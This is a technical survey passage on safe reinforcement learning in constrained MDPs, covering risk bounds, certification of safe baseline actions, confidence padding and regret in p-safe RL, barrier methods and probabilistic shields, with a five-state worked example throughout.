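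Using a fixed T where loops exist can break the guarantee. Suppose each survived visit to the buffer leads back there with probability 0.99 and otherwise to the goal. A designer who assumes T = 5 will set q to 0.9 to meet a risk limit of 0.5. If the untested action always leads into U, the risk is actually 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.92.

The designer can impose a T by cutting every episode short. The 2024 pseudocode does roughly this, since its inner loop stops at step T, while the 2026 pseudocode sets no limit. Cutting episodes short makes the theorem true, but it requires an agent that can stop safely wherever it is, such as a robot vacuum cleaner but not a drone in flight.

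Another repair is to allow for the few episodes that run longer than T. Entries into U within the first T steps have a total probability of at most Tk, where k is the largest hazard per step, and later entries are possible only if the episode lasts that long. So

$$S(x)\ \le\ T\,k+\Pr(\tau>T).$$

If each step ends the episode with probability 0.5, an episode lasts more than ten steps with a probability of about 0.001. Under a limit of p = 0.01, that leaves 0.009 for the first ten steps, or 0.0009 per step. Tarbouriech and colleagues calculate the probability that an episode lasts more than n steps by summing the starting state's row in Qⁿ, where Q is the matrix of transition probabilities between living states. The designer therefore has to know Q, or at least enough about it to bound this probability.

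The 2026 version is also more conservative than necessary. It lets the agent leave the forbidden set and continue to the goal, and its T covers the whole journey, but the risk depends only on the steps before the first entry. If there are at most 10 such steps and recovery can take another 30, the theorem uses T = 40 and permits only a quarter of the hazard that it could.

### Counting visits to the buffer instead of steps

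A bound based on the average number of buffer visits avoids the need for a maximum length. The risk is the average total hazard, so if k is the largest hazard per buffer visit and V(x) is the expected total number of buffer visits from x, then

$$S(x)=\sum_{z\in B}\mathbb E[\text{visits to } z]\sum_a\pi(a|z)\,\kappa(z,a)\ \le\ k\,V(x).$$

V is finite whenever the policy is certain to end the episode. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) notes that in a finite MDP, a policy that is certain to reach the goal from every state reaches it in finite expected time. The same holds here for reaching either the goal or the forbidden set. In the opening example, the agent visits the buffer 1/0.136 ≈ 7.35 times on average, so the exact risk is 0.04 × 7.35 = 0.294.

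The baseline policy is the same except that V replaces T in the formula for q. This change helps most when the agent spends little of its time near danger. For example, a delivery robot's episodes might last up to 1,000 steps, of which four on average are beside a staircase. Under a limit of 0.1, the bound with T permits a hazard of 0.0001 per step, while the bound with V permits 0.025 per visit, 250 times as much.

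V depends on where the untested actions lead, and some of them may bring the agent straight back to the buffer. The designer can remove this dependence by counting every untested action in the buffer as an accident. Until the agent takes an untested action there, it behaves exactly like a second agent that always takes the safe action in the buffer and otherwise follows the same policy. On each buffer visit, the chance of an accident in this wider sense is at most k = 1 − q(1 − h). The risk is therefore at most k times the average number of buffer visits the second agent makes.

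The agent can estimate the average number of buffer visits per episode without trying any untested action there. In the five-state example, an agent that always takes action 2 in the buffer visits it 1.1 times per episode on average. With q = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, close to the true risk of 0.0872. The designer can lower q to 0.545 and still satisfy the bound for p = 0.5, with a true risk of about 0.38. In the looping example, the average is 100 visits, so q must be at least 0.995. The risk is then 0.33, within the limit of 0.5 that the agent exceeded under the assumption T = 5.

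An average measured from a limited number of episodes can still mislead. Suppose the agent usually visits the buffer twice per episode, but in one episode out of 10,000 it gets caught in a loop and visits 100,000 times. The true average is about 12, but after 100 episodes the agent will most likely have seen only ordinary episodes and estimated an average of 2. The average also applies to only one policy outside the buffer, so the agent can no longer act freely there.

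### Where h could come from

Methods in this field often assume a known safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) describes a 2021 method by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang that needs one in every state, and a 2023 method by Shi, Liang and Shroff that needs a known set of safe states and moves. Mazumdar and colleagues assume less than the 2021 method because they need safe actions only in the buffer. They don't say how the designer would find these actions or establish a value for h.

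Sometimes h follows from how a machine works. A robot arm whose motors lock when the power fails can stop at any time, and its makers may have measured how often the lock slips. Otherwise, someone has to test the safe action. If a simulator can start in any chosen buffer state, the designer can take it there many times and count the entries into U.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical bound suited to such counts, but applies it to whole episodes of a finished policy. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures in N independent trials would have probability δ, where k is the number of failures observed. With no failures, this is the exact form of the 3/n rule, but the bound can also be used when some trials fail. To show with 95% confidence that h is at most 0.05, the designer needs 59 trials without an entry into U, or 93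 trials with one entry.

Stricter limits require many more trials. With p = 0.01 and T = 100, h can be at most 0.0001, and each buffer state needs about 30,000 clean trials. If there are 20 buffer states and the designer wants 95% confidence in all the bounds together, each state needs about 60,000 trials, for a total of 1.2 million. That many may be feasible in a simulator but probably not on a physical robot.

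Running many trials doesn't help much when the true failure rate is close to the limit. In one of the tests by GS and colleagues, a policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes, where a failure meant missing the goal or exceeding a safety budget. The upper bound, adjusted for 12 such tests, was 5.1%, so the test could not show that the policy met the 5% limit. The baseline has the same difficulty with h, because a safe action whose true hazard is just below p/T is good enough but very hard to certify.

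Proof can replace part of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) estimates how often software fails by proving that it works on some inputs and sampling only the rest. In the paper's main example, a proof covers about 99.43% of the inputs the program will receive, and the remaining 0.57% need testing. If a designer could prove that braking is harmless in the same share of conditions, the hazard within the remaining conditions could be as high as 0.0001/0.0057, or 0.0175, without the overall hazard exceeding 0.0001. Showing that the hazard is within this limit would take about 170 clean trials in those conditions, instead of 30,000 overall. The designer would need to know how often the remaining conditions occur and be able to reproduce them.

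All of these numbers apply only to the environment where they were measured. When GS and colleagues mildly randomised the layout of the car's surroundings, one policy exceeded its safety budget in 91% of episodes, up from 20%. That policy came from an algorithm with no safety constraint, so a well-chosen safe action should be less fragile. But a value of h from a simulator is only as accurate as the simulator's dynamics next to U, the part of the system that the designer knows least about.

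### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as keeping a robot balanced or patrolling a building, have no goal that ends the episode. T and V may then both be infinite, and the risk is usually 1 from every state, whether the policy is careful or reckless. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead measures safety by how fast the probability of survival falls over time.

Let Z(t,x) be the probability that an agent starting in x has not entered U after t steps. For large t, under suitable conditions,

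$$Z(t,x)\approx c\,\phi(x)\,\gamma^{t},$$

where c is a constant, γ is the decay rate and φ(x) is a score for the starting state. The score is zero in U, and its average after one step is γ times its current value, whichever living state the agent starts from. In mathematical terms, γ and φ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the process restricted to living states. A value of γ closer to 1 means a safer policy, while φ shows which states are safer under that policy.

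Suppose a patrolling robot has one ordinary state and one buffer state. From the ordinary state, it moves to the buffer with probability 0.1 on each step. In the buffer it faces a hazard of 0.04, and if it survives, it returns to the ordinary state. The eigenvalue is γ ≈ 0.9964. The robot has about a 70% chance of surviving 100 steps if it starts in the ordinary state and about a 67% chance if it starts in the buffer. From the ordinary state, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 2.6%. Cutting the hazard to 0.004 would raise that to about 70%.

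The baseline policy still gives a guarantee in this setting. If the hazard never exceeds k, the agent survives each step with probability at least 1 − k, so γ is at least 1 − k. For the patrolling robot, γ is at least 0.96, which guarantees only a 1.7% chance of surviving 100 steps. The true chance is higher, at 70%, because the robot spends only about a tenth of its time in the buffer. The bound with T is loose for the same reason.

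EigenSafe learns γ and φ from recorded transitions, so it needs no model of the system. To make a policy safer, it requires the average score after each action to be at least γ₀ times the current score, where γ₀ is a target close to 1. If this holds for every state and action, γ is at least γ₀. Jang and colleagues report that EigenSafe balanced reward and survival better than three other algorithms in four simulated control tasks.

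They also used the scores to filter the actions of a robot arm that poured almonds into a pan. At each step the robot generated 50 candidate actions and took the one with the tenth-highest safety score. Choosing the highest-scoring action worked less well, because it favoured actions unlike those in the data, and the scores for such actions were unreliable.

EigenSafe cannot provide the knowledge that the baseline policy requires. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on examples of failure, and the data for the almond task included 203 failed attempts. They also warn that the method may overestimate safety early in training, when an agent that learns by acting most needs protection.

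The decay rate is also a poor measure of risk in tasks that have a goal. If the goal counts as a safe state that the agent never leaves, the probability of survival levels off at 1 minus the risk. The dominant eigenvalue is then 1 for any policy that can reach the goal, whether its risk is 0.01 or 0.5. If the calculation excludes the goal, the eigenvalue instead measures how quickly long episodes become rare, which helps bound the probability that an episode lasts more than T steps.

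## Learning a rewarding policy under confidence bounds, 2020 to 2026

The baseline policy keeps the agent safe, but in the five-state example it collects a reward of only 2.32 per episode, compared with 3.97 for the best policy within the same risk limit. To close the gap, the agent has to plan with transition probabilities estimated from its own episodes and allow for errors in those estimates. Algorithms that do this date from 2020. They solve a linear program before each episode and tighten the risk limit where the agent has little data.

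Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy. Most proven bounds on regret grow like √K, so the bound on the average loss per episode falls like 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

### From limited violations to none

The OptCMDP algorithm in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) is optimistic. It considers every MDP consistent with the data and plans for the one that allows the most reward. If a poorly known action yields less reward than expected, the agent still learns about it. The true MDP is very likely among the candidates, so the planning problem has a solution from the first episode. But a policy that is safe in the most favourable candidate may be unsafe in reality. Efroni and colleagues prove only that the total excess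 over the limit grows no faster than about √K over K episodes. If it were exactly √K, the agent could enter U about 100 more times in 10,000 episodes than the limit allows.

They also propose two penalty-based algorithms that need less computation but have a weaker guarantee, which lets careful episodes offset dangerous ones. Under a limit of 0.5, an agent that alternates between risks of 0.9 and 0.1 would count as having no violations, because its average risk is 0.5.

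Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, removed the violations by estimating costs pessimistically. Their OptPess-LP algorithm requires a known policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below the limit τ. It adds an error margin to every estimated cost and accepts a policy only if the raised cost stays within the limit. No policy passes at first, so the agent follows the known policy until that policy's raised cost falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never uses an unsafe policy, and its regret over K episodes still grows like √K, multiplied by 1/(τ − c⁰).

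Liu and colleagues also consider a designer who knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. The total violation then stays below a constant, however long the agent learns, but the constant is large. Its main factor is H⁴|X|³|A|/(τ − c⁰)², where H is the number of steps per episode, |X| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. In the five-state example, with two actions, H = 5 and a margin τ − c⁰ of 0.41, this factor is about 900,000. Careful episodes can also offset dangerous ones in the total.

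In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that the agent fell back on the known policy for long stretches because the raised costs discouraged exploration. Their own algorithm, also called DOPE, keeps the raised costs but plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, and adds a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions. Every policy it uses is safe with probability at least 1 − 5δ, and its regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √|X|.

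Bura and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times on small problems, including one where a device streaming media may use the fast connection only part of the time. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the constraint, while OptCMDP broke it often. DOPE's cumulative loss of reward also switched sooner from linear growth to the slower √K growth.

### How p-safe RL plans each episode

In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues adapted this approach to episodes of random length, with a limit on the probability of entering U before reaching the goal. Their algorithm, p-safe RL, builds its own baseline from one safe action in each buffer state, so the designer doesn't have to supply a complete safe policy.

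1. It estimates each transition probability P̂(x,a,y) as the share of trials of action a in state x that led to y. Adding these shares over the forbidden states gives an estimated hazard κ̂(x,a).

2. It gives each estimate an error width,

$$\epsilon(x,a,y)=\sqrt{\frac{4\hat P(1-\hat P)L}{N}}+\frac{14L}{3N},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2|X||A|K}{\delta},$$

where P̂ stands for P̂(x,a,y) and N is the number of trials of the pair (x,a), counted as 1 if there were none. The total width ε̂(x,a) is the sum of these widths over all next states y.

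3. It forms the uncertainty set, which contains all transition probabilities P̃ that differ from the estimates by no more than their widths.

4. It adds a bonus to the reward of each pair, in proportion to ε̂(x,a), so that unfamiliar actions look attractive.

5. It looks for the occupation measure γ and the transition probabilities P̃ that together give the highest total of reward and bonus, subject to the usual flow equations under P̃ and to the padded risk limit

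$$\sum_{x\in H}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,\big[\hat\kappa(x,a)+3\hat\epsilon(x,a)\big]\le p.$$

6. If a solution exists, the agent follows the resulting policy for the whole episode. Otherwise it follows the baseline. Either way, it adds the new observations to its counts.

The formula in step 2 comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives narrow confidence intervals for outcomes that the agent has seen almost always or almost never. For these outcomes, the square-root term is close to zero, and the remaining term shrinks like 1/N, much faster than 1/√N.

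Step 5 isn't yet a linear program, because the flow equations multiply γ by P̃ and both are unknown. Efroni and colleagues had solved this problem by treating each product as a single variable,

$$g(x,a,y)=\gamma(x,a)\,\tilde P(x,a,y).$$

Summing g over y gives back γ, and the limits on P̃ become the linear constraints

$$(\hat P-\epsilon)\sum_z g(x,a,z)\ \le\ g(x,a,y)\ \le\ (\hat P+\epsilon)\sum_z g(x,a,z).$$

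For the five-state example, this extended linear program has 30 variables instead of 6.

An untried action has an estimated hazard of zero, but the padding more than corrects for this. With five states, two actions, δ = 0.01 and K = 10,000, the padding for an untried action is about 1,200. Under a limit of 0.5, the plan can therefore include that action at most 0.0004 times per episode on average.

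### Why the chosen policies are safe

The proof assumes that every estimate lies within its width of the true probability. Mazumdar and colleagues show that this holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ for all states, actions and episodes at once, by adding up the failure probabilities of the individual estimates. With δ = 0.01, the confidence is at least 98% for the whole run. Unlike the guarantee of Mestres and colleagues, this one doesn't weaken with every update, but the designer has to fix the number of episodes, K, in advance. Planning for a longer run makes little difference, since ten times as many episodes raise L by only 2.3.

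The remaining task is to compare the true risk S of the chosen policy with the risk Ŝ that the planner calculates from κ̂ and P̃ without the padding. Replacing the planner's numbers with the true ones, one step at a time, gives

$$S(x_0)-\hat S(x_0)=\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\Big(\kappa-\hat\kappa+\sum_{y\in H}\big(P-\tilde P\big)S(y)\Big)\right],$$

where κ, κ̂, P and P̃ all refer to the pair that the agent chooses at time t. The estimated hazard can be too low by at most one width ε̂. The transition error can be twice as large, because P̃ may lie one width from the estimate on one side and the true probability one width away on the other. A wrong next state changes the risk by at most 1, because risk is a probability. Each step therefore adds at most 3ε̂ to the difference. The true risk is at most the padded total, which the program has kept within p.

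An error in an estimated transition probability can matter more in DOPE because it may add a unit of cost at every remaining step. DOPE therefore multiplies the transition widths by H in its padding.

The published constraint uses three full widths for each possible next state, which is more than the argument requires. A forbidden state enters only the hazard error, which takes one width. A living state enters only the transition error, which takes two. The goal carries no further risk, so it takes none. With three living states, one forbidden state and one goal, the padding could therefore be seven widths instead of the published fifteen.

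### What the caution costs

In the example, action 2 in state 3 always leads to the goal, so the square-root term in its confidence width is zero and only 14L/(3N) remains. With δ = 0.01 and an assumed run of 10,000 episodes, L is 16.8. The padding is then 3 × 5 × 78.5/N, or about 1,177/N, which falls to 0.1 only after about 11,800 visits. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure would limit the same action's hazard to 0.1.

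This factor of almost 400 arises partly because the confidence must cover every pair and episode at once, which replaces 3 with 16.8. The rest comes from the constant 14/3 in the inequality, the five next states and the three widths. Some of this is avoidable, because the proof first derives widths based on 7/3 times a slightly larger logarithm, then replaces them with simpler ones that are almost twice as wide.

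| Padding for a harmless action | Visits until it falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| As published | 11,800 |
| With the narrower widths from the proof | 6,400 |
| With seven individual widths instead of fifteen | 5,500 |
| With both changes | 3,000 |

Risky actions need more data because their outcomes vary. Action 1 in state 3 has a hazard of 0.8, and the published padding for it falls to 0.1 only after about 60,000 visits.

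An agent in the five-state example visits each state at most once per episode, so it cannot reach any of the published figures within 10,000 episodes. The padding also applies in state 1, which every episode visits and which has no hazard. After 10,000 episodes under the baseline, even the most favourable plan has a padded risk of about 0.68, above the limit of 0.5, so the program has no solution and the agent follows the baseline to the end. In a run of 20,000 episodes, the agent would find its first solution after about 15,000. With the narrower widths from the proof, it would find one after about 8,000.

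The program could also cap κ̂ + 3ε̂ at 1, because the agent's chance of ever entering U after taking any action is at most 1. The true risk still could not exceed the padded total. An untried action would then be assigned a risk of 1 instead of 1,200. When the other actions are well known and their risk is well below the limit, the agent could try such an action hundreds or thousands of times as often.

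### The entropy-regularised version and its regret bound

In 2026, Mazumdar and colleagues extended p-safe RL to agents that can leave the forbidden set, and proved a regret bound. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the regret after K episodes is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{p-p_s}\,|X|\sqrt{|A|\,T^3K},$$

ignoring logarithms. In this formula p_s is the baseline's true risk from the starting state, and T is the maximum episode length.

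A regret bound of this kind is informative only for very long runs. In the five-state example, with the rewards divided by ten as in the 2026 paper, the baseline policy has a regret of 0.165 per episode. If the hidden constants and logarithms are taken as 1, the bound after K episodes is about 190√K, which is larger than the regret of always following the baseline until K reaches about 1.3 million.

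They also found that the policy changes abruptly between episodes. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of permitted plans, and a small change in the estimates can make another corner slightly better. The five-state example shows how different neighbouring solutions can be: one plan randomises in state 1, while a slightly more cautious one randomises in state 3. Their second algorithm, ER-pSRL, replaces the reward bonus with an entropy term, which curves the objective so that the best plan shifts gradually. If ξ is the expected number of times the agent takes a given action in a given state, the term is

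$$\alpha\,\hat\epsilon(x,a)\cdot\frac{\xi}{2T}\ln\frac{2T}{\xi+\eta},\qquad \alpha=\frac{8T^2}{(p-p_s)\,\ln\frac{2T}{T+\eta}},$$

where η is a small smoothing constant. The logarithm is largest when ξ is small, so the plan gains by spreading its visits over more actions. The padded risk limit stays the same, and so does the safety proof.

Mazumdar and colleagues state a regret bound for this version without the factor 1/(p − p_s). They conclude that it stays useful even when the baseline's risk is close to the limit. Their appendix doesn't establish this. The proof divides the regret into a part due to transition errors, which doesn't contain the margin p − p_s, and a part due to the entropy term, which is

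$$\frac{\alpha}{2T}\,\ln\frac{2T}{\eta}\times(\text{total error width over all episodes}).$$

This expression contains 1/(p − p_s) because α does. It is a constant multiple of the corresponding part of the earlier proof, where the bonus is 4T/(p − p_s) times the width. The constant is about 6.8 for T = 5 and η = 0.1. The last line of the new proof drops the margin without an argument, but the new proof does support a bound of the same order as for the version without entropy.

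If the stronger bound were correct, it would settle whether algorithms that are safe in every episode can avoid regret that scales with √K divided by the margin. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe that all existing algorithms of this kind have regret of that order, and they call it open whether the division by the margin can be avoided. They also cite a lower bound for bandits, which are problems with a single decision per episode. Regret in bandits must be at least of order 1/margin², so no algorithm can avoid the harm from a vanishing margin in that setting.

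### What the experiments test

Mazumdar and colleagues compare their two algorithms on the five-state example with p = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and T = 5, averaging over five runs. The entropy version's results varied less between episodes, and its total regret was lower. Neither algorithm exceeded the risk limit. Knowing the buffer in advance also reduced the regret. The policies changed during these runs, so the runs must have lasted more than about 15,000 episodes or used narrower confidence widths than the published formula gives.

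The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. Mazumdar and colleagues chose α so that the entropy term is never smaller than the bonus it replaces. In the five-state example, where no action occurs more than once per episode, the entropy term is three to seven times as large. The lower regret may therefore come from stronger encouragement to explore. Running the plain algorithm with a bonus five times as large would help separate the two explanations, but they do not report such a test. They also do not compare their algorithms with DOPE or OptPess-LP.

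Five runs without a violation are weak evidence for a guarantee that should hold in 98% of runs. They are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, by the exact form of the rule of three. DOPE's 20 runs without a violation lower this limit to 14%. In both cases the evidence for safety is the proof, and violations would be surprising with padding this wide.

### The baseline's unknown risk

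The bonus in the 2026 version contains p_s, the baseline's true risk, which the agent can't calculate without knowing the transition probabilities. Mazumdar and colleagues could calculate it in their experiment because they had built the example. Using 0.116 for p_s instead of the correct 0.087 makes the bonus about 8% larger and does no harm.

The obvious substitute is the certified risk from the baseline theorem, T(1 − q(1 − h)). If the designer chooses the smallest permitted q, this risk equals p, so the certified margin is zero and the bonus is infinite. In the five-state example, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the certified risk from 0.5 to 0.25 but halves the rate at which the agent tries untested actions.

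A wrong value of p_s cannot make the agent unsafe, because the safety proof depends only on the padded limit and not on the bonus. It does affect how fast the agent learns and whether the regret bound applies. The 2024 version avoids this problem by using ε̂ itself as the bonus, but it has no regret theorem. In that version, Mazumdar and colleagues argued that the policy converges to the best one as the widths shrink to zero. This requires the agent to keep trying every relevant action, and they didn't prove that it does.

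Liu and colleagues offer a better solution in an appendix. The agent follows the known policy and measures its average cost until the gap between that average and the limit is at least three times the measurement error. With high probability, the average plus the measurement error is then a valid upper bound on the policy's cost, and it leaves at least half of the true margin. In the five-state example, applying the same rule to a count of entries into U takes at most about 700 episodes, with K = 10,000 and 99% confidence. Using the estimated margin instead of the true one at most doubles the bonus.

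Kitamura and colleagues use the known policy even more sparingly. Their algorithm returns to it only while the error in that policy's estimated safety exceeds a threshold set by the margin. The number of episodes that use the known policy grows only with the logarithm of K. The method also works for some systems with very many states, provided their transition probabilities depend linearly on known features.

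If the designer has no safe policy, some unsafe episodes seem unavoidable. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent starts with an estimation phase in which any policy may be unsafe. Every later policy is safe with high probability, so the total violation is at most the length of this phase times the largest possible violation per episode.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) requires only that the final policy be safe and close to optimal. This takes on the order of |X||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ε is the permitted loss of reward and ζ measures how far below the limit a policy can stay. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, |X||A|H³/ε² episodes are enough. With H = 5 and ζ = 0.5, strict safety therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes.

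### Approaching the limit from inside

OptCMDP, OptPess-LP, DOPE and p-safe RL all plan with an estimated model, and the number of probabilities to estimate grows with the number of states and actions. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, avoid the model. Their method, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, adjusts the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in small steps that keep it on the safe side of the limit. Applied to a risk limit, it would maximise

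$$J(\pi)+\eta\,\ln\big(p-S(\pi)\big),$$

where J is the expected reward, S the risk from the start, and η a positive constant that the designer chooses. The logarithm is called a barrier because it falls towards minus infinity as the risk approaches p.

In the five-state example, each extra unit of risk near the best policy adds 3.4375 in reward. The barrier offsets this gain when η/(p − S) = 3.4375. With η = 0.1, the policy stops at a risk of 0.471 and earns 3.87, exactly 0.1 less than the best policy within the limit. A smaller η loses less reward but lets the policy come closer to the limit, where the steps must be more accurate.

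The agent estimates the reward, the constraint and their gradients by averaging over sampled episodes, and it limits the size of each step so that the next policy is still safe. Under technical conditions on the family of policies, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that every policy in the sequence is safe with high probability, and that the last one is within about ε of the best, apart from an error that depends on how well the family can represent good policies. This takes about ε⁻⁶ samples, so reducing ε tenfold takes a million times as many, compared with a hundred times as many episodes for an algorithm with regret of order √K.

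The barrier method also needs a strictly safe policy to start from, because the logarithm is undefined when the risk is at or above the limit. The baseline built from one safe action per buffer state could be that policy. Its true risk in the example is 0.087, but the agent would not need to know this in advance because it measures the remaining margin as it goes.

Ni and Kamgarpour use a discounted constraint, in which later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, an entry into U after 100 steps counts as 0.37 of an entry, so the true risk may be higher than the constrained quantity. If episodes last at most T steps, the designer can correct for this by multiplying the limit by 0.99^(T − 1), which lowers it by 4% when T = 5.

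Small limits are harder to handle because the agent has to measure its margin by counting whole episodes that end in U. Estimating a risk to within 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 2.6 million episodes under Hoeffding's inequality, which Ni and Kamgarpour use for their estimates. With a limit of p = 0.01, the agent would need roughly that many episodes for each update near the limit.

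## Blocking risky actions when the transition graph is known, 2015 to 2026

In the five-state example, p-safe RL needs thousands of visits to state 3 to establish that action 2 has a low hazard there. A designer who knows which moves are possible can skip these visits. The transition graph of an MDP lists, for each state and action, the next states that have a positive probability, but not the probabilities themselves. For action 2 in state 3, the graph has a single arrow, to the goal, so the hazard must be zero.

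Most methods that use a known transition graph build a shield, a component that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks it if it is too risky. The agent otherwise learns from rewards as usual.

### What the graph decides

In a finite MDP, the graph alone determines whether the agent can avoid U with certainty. The designer starts with all the living and goal states and repeatedly removes every living state in which each action has an arrow to U or to a removed state, until no more can be removed. In any living state that remains, the agent has an action that leads only to remaining states, so it can stay out of U forever. From a removed state, every policy has a positive risk of entering U.

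In the five-state example, this procedure removes nothing, because action 2 has no arrow into U from state 2 or state 3. An agent that takes action 2 in both states therefore has no risk, whatever the probabilities are.

When the risk limit is above zero, the graph is not always enough to tell whether a policy meets it. In states 2 and 3, action 1 can lead to the forbidden state or to the goal, and the graph is the same whether the hazard is 0.01 or 0.8. An agent that always takes action 1 in these states would meet a limit of 0.5 with the first hazard but exceed it with the second.

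The designer can still use part of the risk limit by assuming that every action with an arrow into U always leads there, as in the baseline policy of Mazumdar and colleagues. Suppose the agent takes action 2 in states 1 and 2 and chooses its action in state 3 by a coin toss. It visits state 3 at most once per episode, so its risk is at most 0.5 in any MDP with this graph. This policy has a true risk of 0.37 and a reward of 3.4, while the best policy without risk has a reward of 2.18. The designer needs to know the transition probabilities to reach the full reward of 3.97.

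The buffer consists of the states with an arrow into U, and a harmless action is one with no such arrow. The buffer and one harmless action for each of its states make up only a small part of the transition graph. The rest of the graph shows how the agent can move between living states, which the buffer alone does not specify.

### Strategies that leave several actions open

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) assumed that the designer knows the transition probabilities but not the costs of the actions. Before learning starts, their method computes a permissive strategy, which allows one or more actions in each state. The strategy is safe if the agent stays within the risk limit whichever allowed actions it chooses.

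To find one, a solver decides which actions to allow and assigns each living state x a number W(x) that is at least the highest risk the agent could then have from there. Every living state must keep at least one action, and the numbers must satisfy

$$W(x)\ \ge\ \kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,W(y)\ \text{ for every allowed } a,\qquad W(x_0)\le p.$$

For p = 0.5, the five-state example has three safe strategies to which the designer cannot add another action.

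| Allowed in state 1 | Allowed in state 2 | Allowed in state 3 | Highest risk | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.224 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 2.10 |
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.18 |

Merging these strategies would allow every policy, including some with a risk of 0.8. Junges and colleagues give a similar example where two choices are each safe alone but together produce a risk of 0.36, above the limit of 0.3. A complete list of such conflicts can be very long. In one family of MDPs, the number of minimal conflicts grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2), where n is roughly the number of states.

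Their algorithm therefore handles one strategy at a time. The agent finds the lowest-cost policy within each strategy using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of every action from experience. The algorithm then excludes that policy and computes another strategy. It stops when the cost is low enough or matches a lower bound. In a 625-state grid where a robot had to avoid a randomly moving janitor, the first strategy contained a policy with the optimal cost of 88.6. In a communication task with 823 states, the best cost fell from 113.3 to 57.3 over three rounds, and the optimum was 54.5.

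The implemented version considers only policies with one fixed action in each state, so it could not find the randomised policy that earns 3.97.

### Scoring actions one at a time

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, gave each action a score of its own. The score is the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after taking the action:

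$$v(x,a)=\kappa(x,a)+\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,S^*(y).$$

An action passes the shield if

$$\delta\,v(x,a)\ \le\ \min_b v(x,b),$$

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, all of them do. With δ = 0.5, an action may have up to twice the lowest risk available in that state.

If the lowest available risk is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and any positive δ blocks every action with a positive score. In the five-state example, the shield then blocks action 1 in states 2 and 3 even if the limit p is 0.5. An additive version of the rule lets an action exceed the lowest risk by a fixed amount. If that amount is below 0.8, this version blocks both dangerous actions; otherwise it allows both, at a risk of up to 0.8.

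The rule can be too lax where some risk is unavoidable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of three states, the last of which has an unavoidable hazard of 0.1. In each of the first two states, the agent can move on safely or take an action with a hazard of 0.1. Taking one risky action raises the total risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which the rule allows with δ = 0.5. Taking both raises it to 0.271, so a limit of 0.2 would permit either action but not both. With twenty such choices, the agent could pass every check and still have a risk of 0.89.

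Judging actions one at a time therefore does not bound the total risk. A passing score means only that a good continuation exists, and the agent may not choose it. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still be unsafe with high probability. They also consider scoring each action by its worst continuation and blocking any action that scores above a fixed limit, but this may leave the agent with no permitted action. In state 1 of the five-state example, either action can lead to a total risk of 0.8, so a limit of 0.5 would block both.

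The shield nevertheless helped in Jansen and colleagues' experiments. In Pac-Man, it looked ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour that they had estimated in small practice mazes. Leaving out the dots that the player collects reduced the model for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

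### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that was already safe. When the limit on risk is zero, a shield that allows only zero-risk actions does both, and the designer can build it from the graph. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states and no loops in which no shield can do both.

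The five-state example shows why. Suppose the agent follows the best policy in state 1, so that it moves to state 2 with probability 0.469 and to state 3 with probability 0.531. One safe policy takes action 1 only in state 2, at a risk of 0.375. Another takes action 1 only in state 3, at a risk of 0.5. A shield that never interferes with safe policies must allow action 1 in each state to permit both policies. It then also allows a policy that takes action 1 in both states, at a risk of 0.8, because when the agent is in state 3, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in state 2.

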